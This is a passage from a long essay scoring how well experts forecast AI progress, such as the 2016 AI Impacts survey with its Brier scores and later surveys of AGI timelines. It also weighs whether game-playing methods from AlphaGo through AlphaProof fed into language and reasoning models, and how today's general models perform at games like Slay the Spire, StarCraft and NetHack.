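Larger collections of predictions are not much more encouraging. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. About a third of the experts' predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the non-experts', and predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala attribute much of the problem to a lack of feedback, since someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years to find out whether the prediction was good.

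A forecast can be scored properly only if it has a date, a probability and a test that other people can apply. Miles Brundage, who had analysed AlphaGo's progress, was one of the few people to publish such forecasts and then score them himself. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports that seven of the 11 forecasts he could settle came true. He had correctly given a 90% chance that AlphaGo would stay unbeaten by people in 2017, but he had also given a 70% chance to superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari game, which did not happen. He judged his record only slightly better than chance. His forecasts were most accurate where he could extend a graph and least accurate where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts.

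### How researchers did on the 2016 survey

The best systematic record of dated forecasts is AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In mid-2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 352 machine-learning researchers each answered questions about four narrow tasks, chosen at random from a list of 32. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

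Levermore (2023) scored the first set of answers in February 2023, using the median answer for each task. He allowed a year for a lab to build the system, so he checked what the researchers had expected within 5.5 years. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

He also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far probabilities were from what happened:

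Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed, or up to 10% if no date had passed.

| Task | Years to 10%, 50% and 90% | Forecast at 5.5 years | Met by February 2023? | Squared error |
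|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2, 5, 10 | 50% | No | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| Write simple Python code | 3, 10, 20 | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |

The rule heavily penalizes forecasters who were nearly right. A straight line between the two Python forecasts gives about 24% at 5.5 years, which would cut the error from 0.81 to 0.57.

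Over all 32 tasks the score was 0.21. Levermore called this fairly good and found that it would have been worse if the researchers had expected everything 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later, so they had judged the overall pace about right. However, a forecaster who gave every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. That forecaster would have needed to know in advance that AI would complete 10 of the 32 tasks, but not which ones.

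The researchers' forecasts scored slightly better than the same forecasts assigned to tasks at random. When Levermore shuffled them among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, but a single shuffle can be unlucky, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27 under his rule.

### Games came late and language came early

Sorting Levermore's verdicts by type of task shows where the researchers went wrong.

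| Type of task | Expected within 5.5 years (median) | Of these, met | Expected later | Of these, met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Robotics | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Language, vision, coding, mathematics and other | 3 | 3 | 19 | 6 |

The four games that the researchers expected soon were poker, StarCraft II, Angry Birds and a set of Atari games that the program could practise for only 20 minutes. Levermore counted only the poker forecast as met. The six tasks that AI achieved earlier than forecast included writing Python code, transcribing noisy speech and answering open-ended questions. The researchers' median forecast for each of the six was ten years, and together they account for 71% of the total error. One of the six involved games, but the task was to explain a program's moves in plain language rather than play.

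This doesn't necessarily mean that games were harder than language, because some of the game tasks demanded more than the famous victories had. The StarCraft system had to play from a video of the screen, whereas AlphaStar received its information through a special interface. The Go task, which the researchers expected slightly later, limited a program to roughly 50,000 practice games, about as many as a top human plays, while AlphaGo Zero had played millions.

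Labs may also have stopped working on games. DeepMind had little reason to build another StarCraft program after AlphaStar succeeded, and Levermore could count only what labs had publicly done, even if they were capable of more. The forecasts' poor record on games therefore partly reflects where labs chose to put their effort. Even so, the researchers misjudged where progress would be fastest, and anyone using game results to track AI between 2019 and 2022 would have missed most of the progress.

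The writer Scott Alexander independently graded the same forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that AI had achieved six tasks earlier than forecast and six later, and was impressed by the lack of bias. He was much less impressed by the 2022 survey, in which AI Impacts asked a mostly new group the same questions. ChatGPT, released three months after that survey closed, could do five of the tasks. The surveyed researchers had expected AI to need four to ten years to achieve those five.

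Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an "easy", "medium" or "hard" problem, whatever the current date. If so, the researchers in 2016 were partly lucky, because their usual answer for medium problems happened to be close to the date ChatGPT arrived. The expected date for a typical task was three years later in the second survey than in the first. It would have been six years later if respondents had repeated the same number of years, and unchanged if they had kept their original dates.

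### The ten-year forecasts fall due

The second set of answers gave the chance of success within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The table scores nine of these forecasts, none of which need rounding. The verdicts are the author's own, and "not shown" means no public demonstration appears to exist.

| Task | Chance within 10 years, given in 2016 | Author's judgement, December 2026 | Squared error |
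|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | Met | 0.09 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video | 70% | Not shown | 0.49 |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 90% | Not shown | 0.81 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 10% | Not shown | 0.01 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 50% | Met | 0.25 |
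| Write simple Python code | 50% | Met | 0.25 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 25% | Met | 0.56 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 5% | Met | 0.90 |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals | 5% | Met, with reservations | 0.90 |

Counting the poker milestone as met is slightly generous, since Pluribus beat professionals in a long series of hands but never entered the World Series. A task marked "not shown" may still be possible. A well-funded lab might be able to beat the best Angry Birds players within a year, in which case the task would count as feasible under the survey's definition.

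The essay forecast depended heavily on how the question was worded. Researchers who were asked for a number of years gave an even chance within seven years, while others from the same population who were asked for a probability gave only a 25% chance within ten years. The first answer was excellent and the second was poor.

The worst errors were in mathematics. In 2016, the median researcher gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students, by 2051. About 25 years before that date, DeepSeek (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90.

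The median forecast for theorems was 50 years, or 2066. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

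That proof alone doesn't settle the survey's theorem task. The task required a system to work routinely and autonomously, and to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Bernhard Riemann had supplied the conjecture. But other results came closer to the full description:

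- **Navier–Stokes.** In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (September 2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.
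- **Matrix multiplication.** Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof that the work needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. People had posed the question, but nobody had known the answer that the proof established.

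"Routinely" seems fair, given several such results within three months. The Riemann proof came a few months after the ten years ended, but the survey's definition covers anything a lab could have done within a further year. The task therefore seems to have become feasible about 40 years before the median forecast. A stricter judge could say the task has not been achieved because people still choose most of the problems. The 5% forecast would then be almost perfect, with a squared error of 0.0025.

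Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They argued that people can forecast progress fairly well when it comes from steady work, but not when it depends on insight. On that view, the researchers' mistake was understandable. But the 2026 proofs suggest that this distinction can shift, because computing power may affect how soon an insight arrives if thousands of AI agents can search for it at once.

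Later forecasters were closer, though still cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The median forecast was reasonable even though the event came 14 years before the deadline, because a 60% forecast that comes true has a squared error of only 0.16. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a group of only 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 for AI solving such a problem on its own (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, 2024), but that question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

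Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress on smaller mathematics tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) both underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and on two language benchmarks. Forecasts can be more accurate over a single year and on familiar tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research skill were mostly accurate.

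### Did game victories change forecasts of human-level AI?

If experts had treated game milestones as strong evidence that general AI was near, their expected dates for it should have moved earlier after each milestone. Several surveys allow a rough check of this.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013, before AlphaGo, which received 170 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares a 2016 survey with its repeats in 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest panel's forecasts.

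| Survey | What counts as human-level AI | Year with a 50% chance | Prominent results since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | – |
| 2016 | Does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | AlphaGo |
| 2022 | Same as 2016 | 2060 | AlphaZero, Libratus, Pluribus, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar; also GPT-3 |
| 2023 | Same as 2016 | 2047 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
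| April–May 2026 | Beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Many stronger language models |

The forecast date moved 21 years later between the first two surveys, although AlphaGo had just won. AI Impacts used a much more demanding definition in the second survey than Müller and Bostrom had in the first, so the shift isn't evidence that AlphaGo made experts more pessimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mistakenly applies Müller and Bostrom's easier definition to the later surveys.

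The years from 2016 to 2022 give a better comparison because the survey questions stayed the same. The expected date for human-level AI moved by only one year, despite the victories at poker and video games. Another team surveyed researchers in 2019 but defined human-level AI differently, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of that survey's data as not comparable.

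One explanation is that the researchers had already expected these wins. In 2016, their median forecasts were three years for poker and five for StarCraft. A forecaster who expects a win in 2019 and sees one that year learns little about when general AI will arrive. Another explanation is that many researchers were not following the games, so they missed results that might have changed their forecasts. In 2022, their median forecast for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027, eight years after Pluribus, though some may have been confused by a question about something AI had already done.

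The large shift came between 2022 and 2023, when the expected date moved 13 years closer. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT became widely known and OpenAI released GPT-4. The 2023 survey invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave almost the same answers as the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

The timing is consistent with language models having persuaded researchers when games had not, but it cannot prove a cause. Nobody surveyed a comparable group that had missed the news about ChatGPT. Open letters about AI risk and new debates about regulation also appeared in the same months, and researchers may have changed their minds because their colleagues did. Game victories could also have made researchers more optimistic before 2022 while disappointments elsewhere cancelled the effect.

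The answers are also unstable. The surveys asked separately when machines would be able to do every human job better and more cheaply than people. That date ought to be close to the one for every task, but researchers gave 2138 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every job moved 26 years later. The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. For every task, the simple median in 2016 was about 2056, while the combined curves gave 2061.

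Metaculus forecasts show timing in more detail because users can change them every day. Alexander describes a question about a fairly modest form of general AI. The forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and then rose again. It dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google published results for its language model PaLM. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm, followed in May. ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely moved the forecast. These changes suggest that forecasters responded more to scale and breadth than to skill at any one task, though several users thought forecasters had simply been slow to react to earlier progress.

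AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when its *FAQ* described them as coming soon. The 2026 panel's date of 2050 looks slightly later than the 2023 figure, but the panel used a different definition and asked when most of its members would agree that general AI exists. Its members also answered before that autumn's mathematical results. Some forecasters expect general AI much sooner, including the AI Futures Project, which shortened its estimates in November 2026.

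## Did the methods that won games lead to general AI?

Forecasts of general AI changed most after advances in language models, but some people who built the game programs argue that work on games contributed a good deal to language models. Demis Hassabis (2026) made this case in *From games to biology and beyond*, on the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match. He credits AlphaGo's approach for later programs that predict protein structures, prove theorems and design algorithms. He also says that Gemini, Google's family of general models, uses some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he does not say which.

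The claim that AlphaGo's approach transferred to general AI could refer to several things that can be reused separately: the neural networks that judged positions, the training loop based on self-play, the tree search, and what the team learned about running a large AI project. Four later DeepMind projects reused different parts.

| Project | How it learned | How it searched | What it took from game research |
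|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero (2019) | Reinforcement learning, separately for each game | Tree search | Nearly everything |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | From known protein structures | No tree search | People and confidence |
| AlphaProof (2024) | From text and human proofs, then reinforcement learning | Tree search | AlphaZero's training loop and search |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | No training of its own; it uses Gemini models | Evolutionary search over programs | The broad idea of proposing candidates and scoring them |

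### MuZero and the missing rulebook

AlphaZero could look ahead only because its designers gave it the exact rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which doesn't need them. MuZero turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each possible action, it predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. It also estimates which actions are promising and how well the game will end. The tree search then uses these predictions instead of the real rules. Training adjusts the hidden state only to make the predictions useful for planning, so it doesn't have to describe the board.

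MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari games. Most real problems don't come with a set of rules, so Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped the method might help solve many of them.

However, MuZero needed 20 billion frames of practice to learn each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Looking further ahead also helped much less in Atari than in Go, possibly because the learned model was less accurate. DeepMind did find a practical use in 2022, when a version of MuZero cut the data needed for YouTube videos by about 4%. Video compression suits the method because a computer can measure the result exactly and can easily practise far more times than a company could practise negotiating contracts.

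### AlphaFold 2 and the link through people

AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is the most famous scientific result that Hassabis traces to AlphaGo. The two projects are historically linked. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, quotes Hassabis as saying that the protein project started "roughly the day we came back" from the match in Seoul. David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Oriol Vinyals, who worked on AlphaStar, were among the co-authors of the AlphaFold 2 paper.

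But the method was very different from AlphaGo's. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained their network on structures that biologists had worked out by experiment. They then used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions it was most confident about, and trained a new network on both sets. The training involved no game or opponent, though it looks a little like self-play because the new network learned partly from the first one's predictions.

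In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 2's network predicts the coordinates of a protein's atoms directly and refines them over several passes, without exploring a tree of alternatives as AlphaGo does. Hassabis overstates the similarity between the two programs in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026). He says that AlphaFold learned the patterns in proteins and then searched only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes, much as AlphaGo considered only promising moves.

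The project also depended on expertise unrelated to games. The first AlphaFold won its competition in 2018 but was not accurate enough for biologists, so the team redesigned the system under John Jumper, who had a background in protein physics. Hassabis told Rothman that Jumper was critical to solving the problem. AlphaGo may well have given DeepMind the confidence to attempt the project, but AlphaFold 2 is not evidence that self-play or tree search works in biology.

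### AlphaProof, the closest descendant

AlphaProof is much better evidence for Hassabis's claim. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it treats a proof as a kind of one-player game in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each move is a *tactic*, a small program that carries out one step of the argument. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains, a tree search tries them out, and Lean rejects any that are invalid. Training then makes the network better at suggesting the tactics that led to proofs, as in AlphaZero.

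AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which encourages short proofs. If a step splits the problem into two parts, AlphaProof must prove both, and the score depends on the longer one. A proof whose parts take three and seven tactics therefore scores −7 rather than −10. This rewards AlphaProof for splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

DeepMind had to change AlphaZero's method to build AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, so self-play produces all the practice positions a program needs. Mathematics has no such starting point, so a Gemini-based model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million formal ones. Many translations changed the meaning of the original, but AlphaProof could still practice on them by trying to prove or disprove each statement.

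The other change was to begin with human knowledge, which AlphaZero had not needed. The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, and then trained on 300,000 steps from human proofs. Hubert and colleagues call the training on text an essential foundation.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, taking two to three days on each. A separate program solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof's success rate on past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, rose with computing time, from 33% with two minutes on one chip to 44% with 12 hours. It reached 58% when it practised on variations of each problem for the equivalent of 500 days on one chip.

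AlphaZero's training loop and search also worked outside games, in formal mathematics, where the rules are exact and every proof can be checked. Other systems have since reached similar or better results with different methods. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), a program called Aristotle still uses tree search, while Seed-Prover 1.5 relies on a model trained to call tools. Seed-Prover solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition.

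### AlphaEvolve and the program it replaced

AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how Gemini models propose changes to existing programs and automatic tests score the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system then gives some of the better programs back to the model to change again. Hassabis compares this to AlphaGo's search for the best move. But evolutionary algorithms are decades older than AlphaGo, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve does not train on the problem it is solving.

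A more informative comparison is with AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind program that applied AlphaZero's method to matrix multiplication by treating the search for a faster procedure as a one-player game. For 4-by-4 matrices, AlphaTensor improved on the best known method only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve, a language model with a simple search, did better even though it was not designed for this problem. It found a procedure for complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it improved the best known solution in about 20% of them.

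Newer systems differ even more from game programs in design. People designed AlphaEvolve's search loop in advance, while the AI agent described in *AgentDiscover* (2026) decides for itself how to run the search.

### Watson's failure in medicine

IBM made a much bolder promise after its Watson system won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful champions, finishing with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. For each clue, Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers. Many small programs then scored each answer, for example by checking whether the dates fitted. A model trained on old clues combined the scores into a confidence level, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if that level was high enough.

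IBM expected the same approach to help doctors. A patient's symptoms and records would replace the clue, and Watson would return a ranked list of diagnoses or treatments. The company said the first products would be ready within about two years.

The results were poor. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors, then shelved it in 2016 without using it to treat patients. University auditors criticised how the hospital managed the contracts but did not assess the technology. A second product, Watson for Oncology, reached hospitals in several countries. At one hospital in India, its breast cancer suggestions matched those of the hospital's specialists in 93% of cases. Agreement with doctors does not show that patients did better, and IBM does not appear to have published a trial showing that they did. In 2018 the health news site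 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

Mismanagement was part of the problem, but medicine was also harder to learn than *Jeopardy!*. A quiz clue has one agreed answer, and IBM had thousands of old clues to train the system on. A cancer patient's records may be incomplete, and nobody can find out how the same patient would have done on another treatment. STAT reported that IBM had trained the system partly on hypothetical patients, so the system learned a few specialists' preferences rather than which treatments worked.

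### Where broad competence came from

Watson found answers in text, whereas later language models learned from text how to do many different tasks. During training, a model reads part of a passage and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its error is

loss = −ln(probability it gave to the actual next token)

Suppose a passage says that a patient is allergic to penicillin, so the doctor prescribes a different antibiotic. If a language model gives "antibiotic" a probability of 5%, its loss on that word is about 3.0, compared with about 0.7 at 50%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over billions of such predictions. Predicting this word takes a little medical knowledge, and predicting others takes arithmetic, law or an idea of what an angry person might say, so a single training goal rewards knowledge of almost anything people write about.

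OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. Brundage had found this kind of transfer missing from AlphaGo. A StarCraft program, by contrast, can play for thousands of years without learning anything about penicillin, because nothing in the game depends on it.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, another leading figure in the field, accept this account. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they acknowledge that agents trained in simulations "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems in the real world. They write that researchers largely gave up learning from experience because models trained on human text could do so many more things. Hassabis told Manyika that such models will undoubtedly form the backbone of any future general AI.

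### How reinforcement learning came back

Before 2024, developers used reinforcement learning mainly to make language models more helpful, with rewards based on people's preferences. With o1, released in September 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning in a way closer to how it is used in games. Models like o1 write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and their developers train them on problems whose answers a computer can check.

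DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the details of a similar system in January 2025. For each question, its R1-Zero model wrote 16 answers, according to Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides. The training method compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in correct answers more likely and the reasoning in wrong ones less likely. As R1-Zero became more accurate, its answers also grew longer.

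The formula also shows why this method needed a capable language model to start with. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 25% chance of solving a problem will get at least one answer right in 99% of groups of 16. With a chance of one in 10,000, it will do so in only about one group in 600. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could start from random play, because even random games of Go produce a winner.

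### What reasoning models owe to poker

The clearest link between games and reasoning models is Noam Brown, who helped build the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus and later worked on o1. In 2015, Claudico, an earlier program from his group, lost to four professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown recalls that poker researchers were then competing mainly by building larger models. He and Sandholm instead had their program search for a better strategy during the hand. Digital Scholarship's *OpenAI and Others Seek New Path to Smarter AI* quotes him as saying that 20 seconds of thinking helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Libratus used this kind of search and won in 2017.

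Language models at the time answered almost immediately, and Brown thought they needed a similar way to use more computation on hard questions. He told Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that in late 2021 he had expected this to take a long time. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought it might not be so hard. Brown says his own estimate was wrong and that OpenAI had convincing results by around October or November 2023. By his account, o1 worked on a problem for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and by 2026 some systems ran for days or weeks.

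Before o1, Brown was already arguing for the value of using more computation at answer time. He discusses it in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), an interview from February 2023.

The specific algorithms from games carried over much less well. A Latent Space host noted that DeepSeek had tried Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used, and found that it did not help much. In the same interview, Brown said that self-play is also hard to reuse. In games like two-player poker it leads towards an equilibrium strategy, but mathematics has no opponent to defend against, and he expects self-play there to produce strange behaviour.

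Poker gave Brown a strong reason to expect more from extra computation, but language researchers had also found their own ways to use it. In 2022 they showed that models solved more problems when prompted to reason step by step. Another technique was to generate many answers and take the most common one. According to Brown's slides, this raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, although the gains stopped before 100 answers.

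### Were games an essential step or a detour?

In *The Second Half*, the AI researcher Shunyu Yao (2025) writes that the field found a single recipe for many tasks only "after several major detours". BestHub's *Why Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* summarises the recipe's ingredients as training on huge amounts of text, enough data and computing power, and treating reasoning as a kind of action. If Yao is right, reinforcement learning could become broadly useful only once language models supplied the knowledge that game programs lacked.

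Silver and Sutton believe that AI lost some of its ability to discover new things when researchers turned to human text. AlphaZero found strategies that nobody had taught it, but a model that only imitates people is unlikely to go far beyond them. They expect the most capable future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, as AlphaZero did, but over months or years and with rewards based on real outcomes such as exam results or a patient's heart rate.

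Both sides accept that game programs were not general and that text made models much broader. The view that games were a detour is more convincing on the source of that breadth, because predicting text did not require self-play or tree search, and the network design behind GPT-3 came from research on machine translation. Games more plausibly contributed to reasoning models, through Brown's work and through experience with large-scale reinforcement learning. Calling games essential is still too strong, because researchers might have reached the same methods from step-by-step prompting and automatically checked answers.

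Internal records from the laboratories could show how much games influenced the people who developed reasoning models. Sutskever co-authored the 2016 AlphaGo paper, so his early confidence may not show that someone could reach the idea without games. Notes from 2021 to 2023 would be more reliable than later interviews, particularly if they showed which experiments a team copied from poker or Go and which came from work on language.

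Experiments could test more directly how much language models depend on techniques from the famous game programs. Researchers could train copies of one language model on the same problems with different reinforcement learning algorithms, including simple ones from the early 1990s. If the old algorithms did nearly as well, that dependence would be small. A version of AlphaProof without any training on text would test how much the game techniques depend on language training. Hubert and colleagues show that reinforcement learning greatly improved their network, but they started measuring after it had learned from text and human proofs.

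The strongest evidence for Silver and Sutton would be a system that became competent across many unrelated tasks without first learning from human text. No such system exists. The AI models behind the mathematical results of 2026 went beyond what people had proved, which fits Silver and Sutton's view that learning by trial and error can produce new knowledge. But those models first learned from human writing. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build AI that learns mainly from experience.

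## Are today's general models good at games, and do their game scores track other abilities?

Unlike AlphaGo and the other winning programs, today's language models can write software, translate and prove theorems, so researchers can now test whether generally capable models are also good at games. If game skill and general capability are linked, these models should play well without special training, and the models that play best should also be best at other tasks.

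General models now play some difficult games well, but at others they remain far behind specialist programs and the best human players. Across a wide range of models, those with higher game scores tend to be better at other tasks too, but game scores are a much poorer guide to other abilities among the few leading models.

### How well general models play

Slay the Spire is a single-player video game in which the player fights up through a tower while building a deck of cards. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI launched SpireClimb, a benchmark in which models play the game by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models had struggled to finish the game six months earlier, but that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty.

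General models still lose most of their runs at the hardest difficulty, while specialist programs win most of theirs. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program that learned Slay the Spire from scratch in about a month on a desktop computer, using AlphaZero's approach and 13.8 million practice games. *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* (Kaneko, 2026) reports on AlphaDefect, a reinforcement learning system for the sequel, trained on 14.2 billion decisions.

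| Game, at or near its hardest setting | Best general model | Specialist program | Top people (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | GPT-6.1 Sol, 20% of runs won | Amber Eye, 90% | 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2 | GPT-6 Astra, 35% | AlphaDefect, about 80% | 95% |

The comparison is rough. Amber Eye played only one of the game's characters and searched up to 262,000 positions before each move, whereas the general models had to navigate the screen. The general models also had the advantage of nearly a decade of writing about the original game. To check how much this mattered, Epoch AI added the sequel, which came out in 2026. The top models still did reasonably well on it, so their scores do not come only from remembered advice.

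StarCraft has been harder for general models, at least as *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tests it. The model has one hour, without internet access, to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of the game AlphaStar played. It starts with example code and a bot that can only mine, and it can run practice games against bots written by people.

GPT-6 Astra came first among nine models in an October 2026 test of writing game-playing bots, but its bots won only about 19 of 270 games (7%) against the three strongest human-written bots. People had far more than an hour to write those bots. Scores depend on programming and good use of practice time as well as strategy. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against strong opponents, although Claude Fable 5.1 did fairly well while practising almost entirely against weak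 ones.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a dungeon game in which a character can die at any moment and lose everything. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language model (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). The win took 37,140 game turns and came on the third attempt. The model could consult outside material, including the game's source code, so it did not have to discover the rules, but it still had to apply that knowledge at the right moment thousands of times. Earlier models could explain the game's dangers but still walked into them.

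General models do best in small games with exact rules. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (*GENSTRAT*, 2026) wrote a program that generates two-player card games with betting, similar to simple poker, so that models cannot have memorised the solutions. They calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of their 50 games and had ten models play against those strategies. The five leading models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal.

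Breaking even against an equilibrium strategy is easier than playing one. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every game to an opponent who notices. The strongest models had this weakness, as they almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. But an opponent who exploited it would have won only about 0.06 chips a deal from them, according to an estimate that assumes they play perfectly everywhere else.

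### From no learning to some learning in five months

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether a general model could improve at a game over a few playthroughs, as a person does, instead of the millions that specialist programs need. It chose Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness, because models were unlikely to have learned much about it in training. The benchmark covers the first five days of the game's story, which contain 21 objectives. A model can keep notes from one playthrough to the next, and only its last few playthroughs count toward its score.

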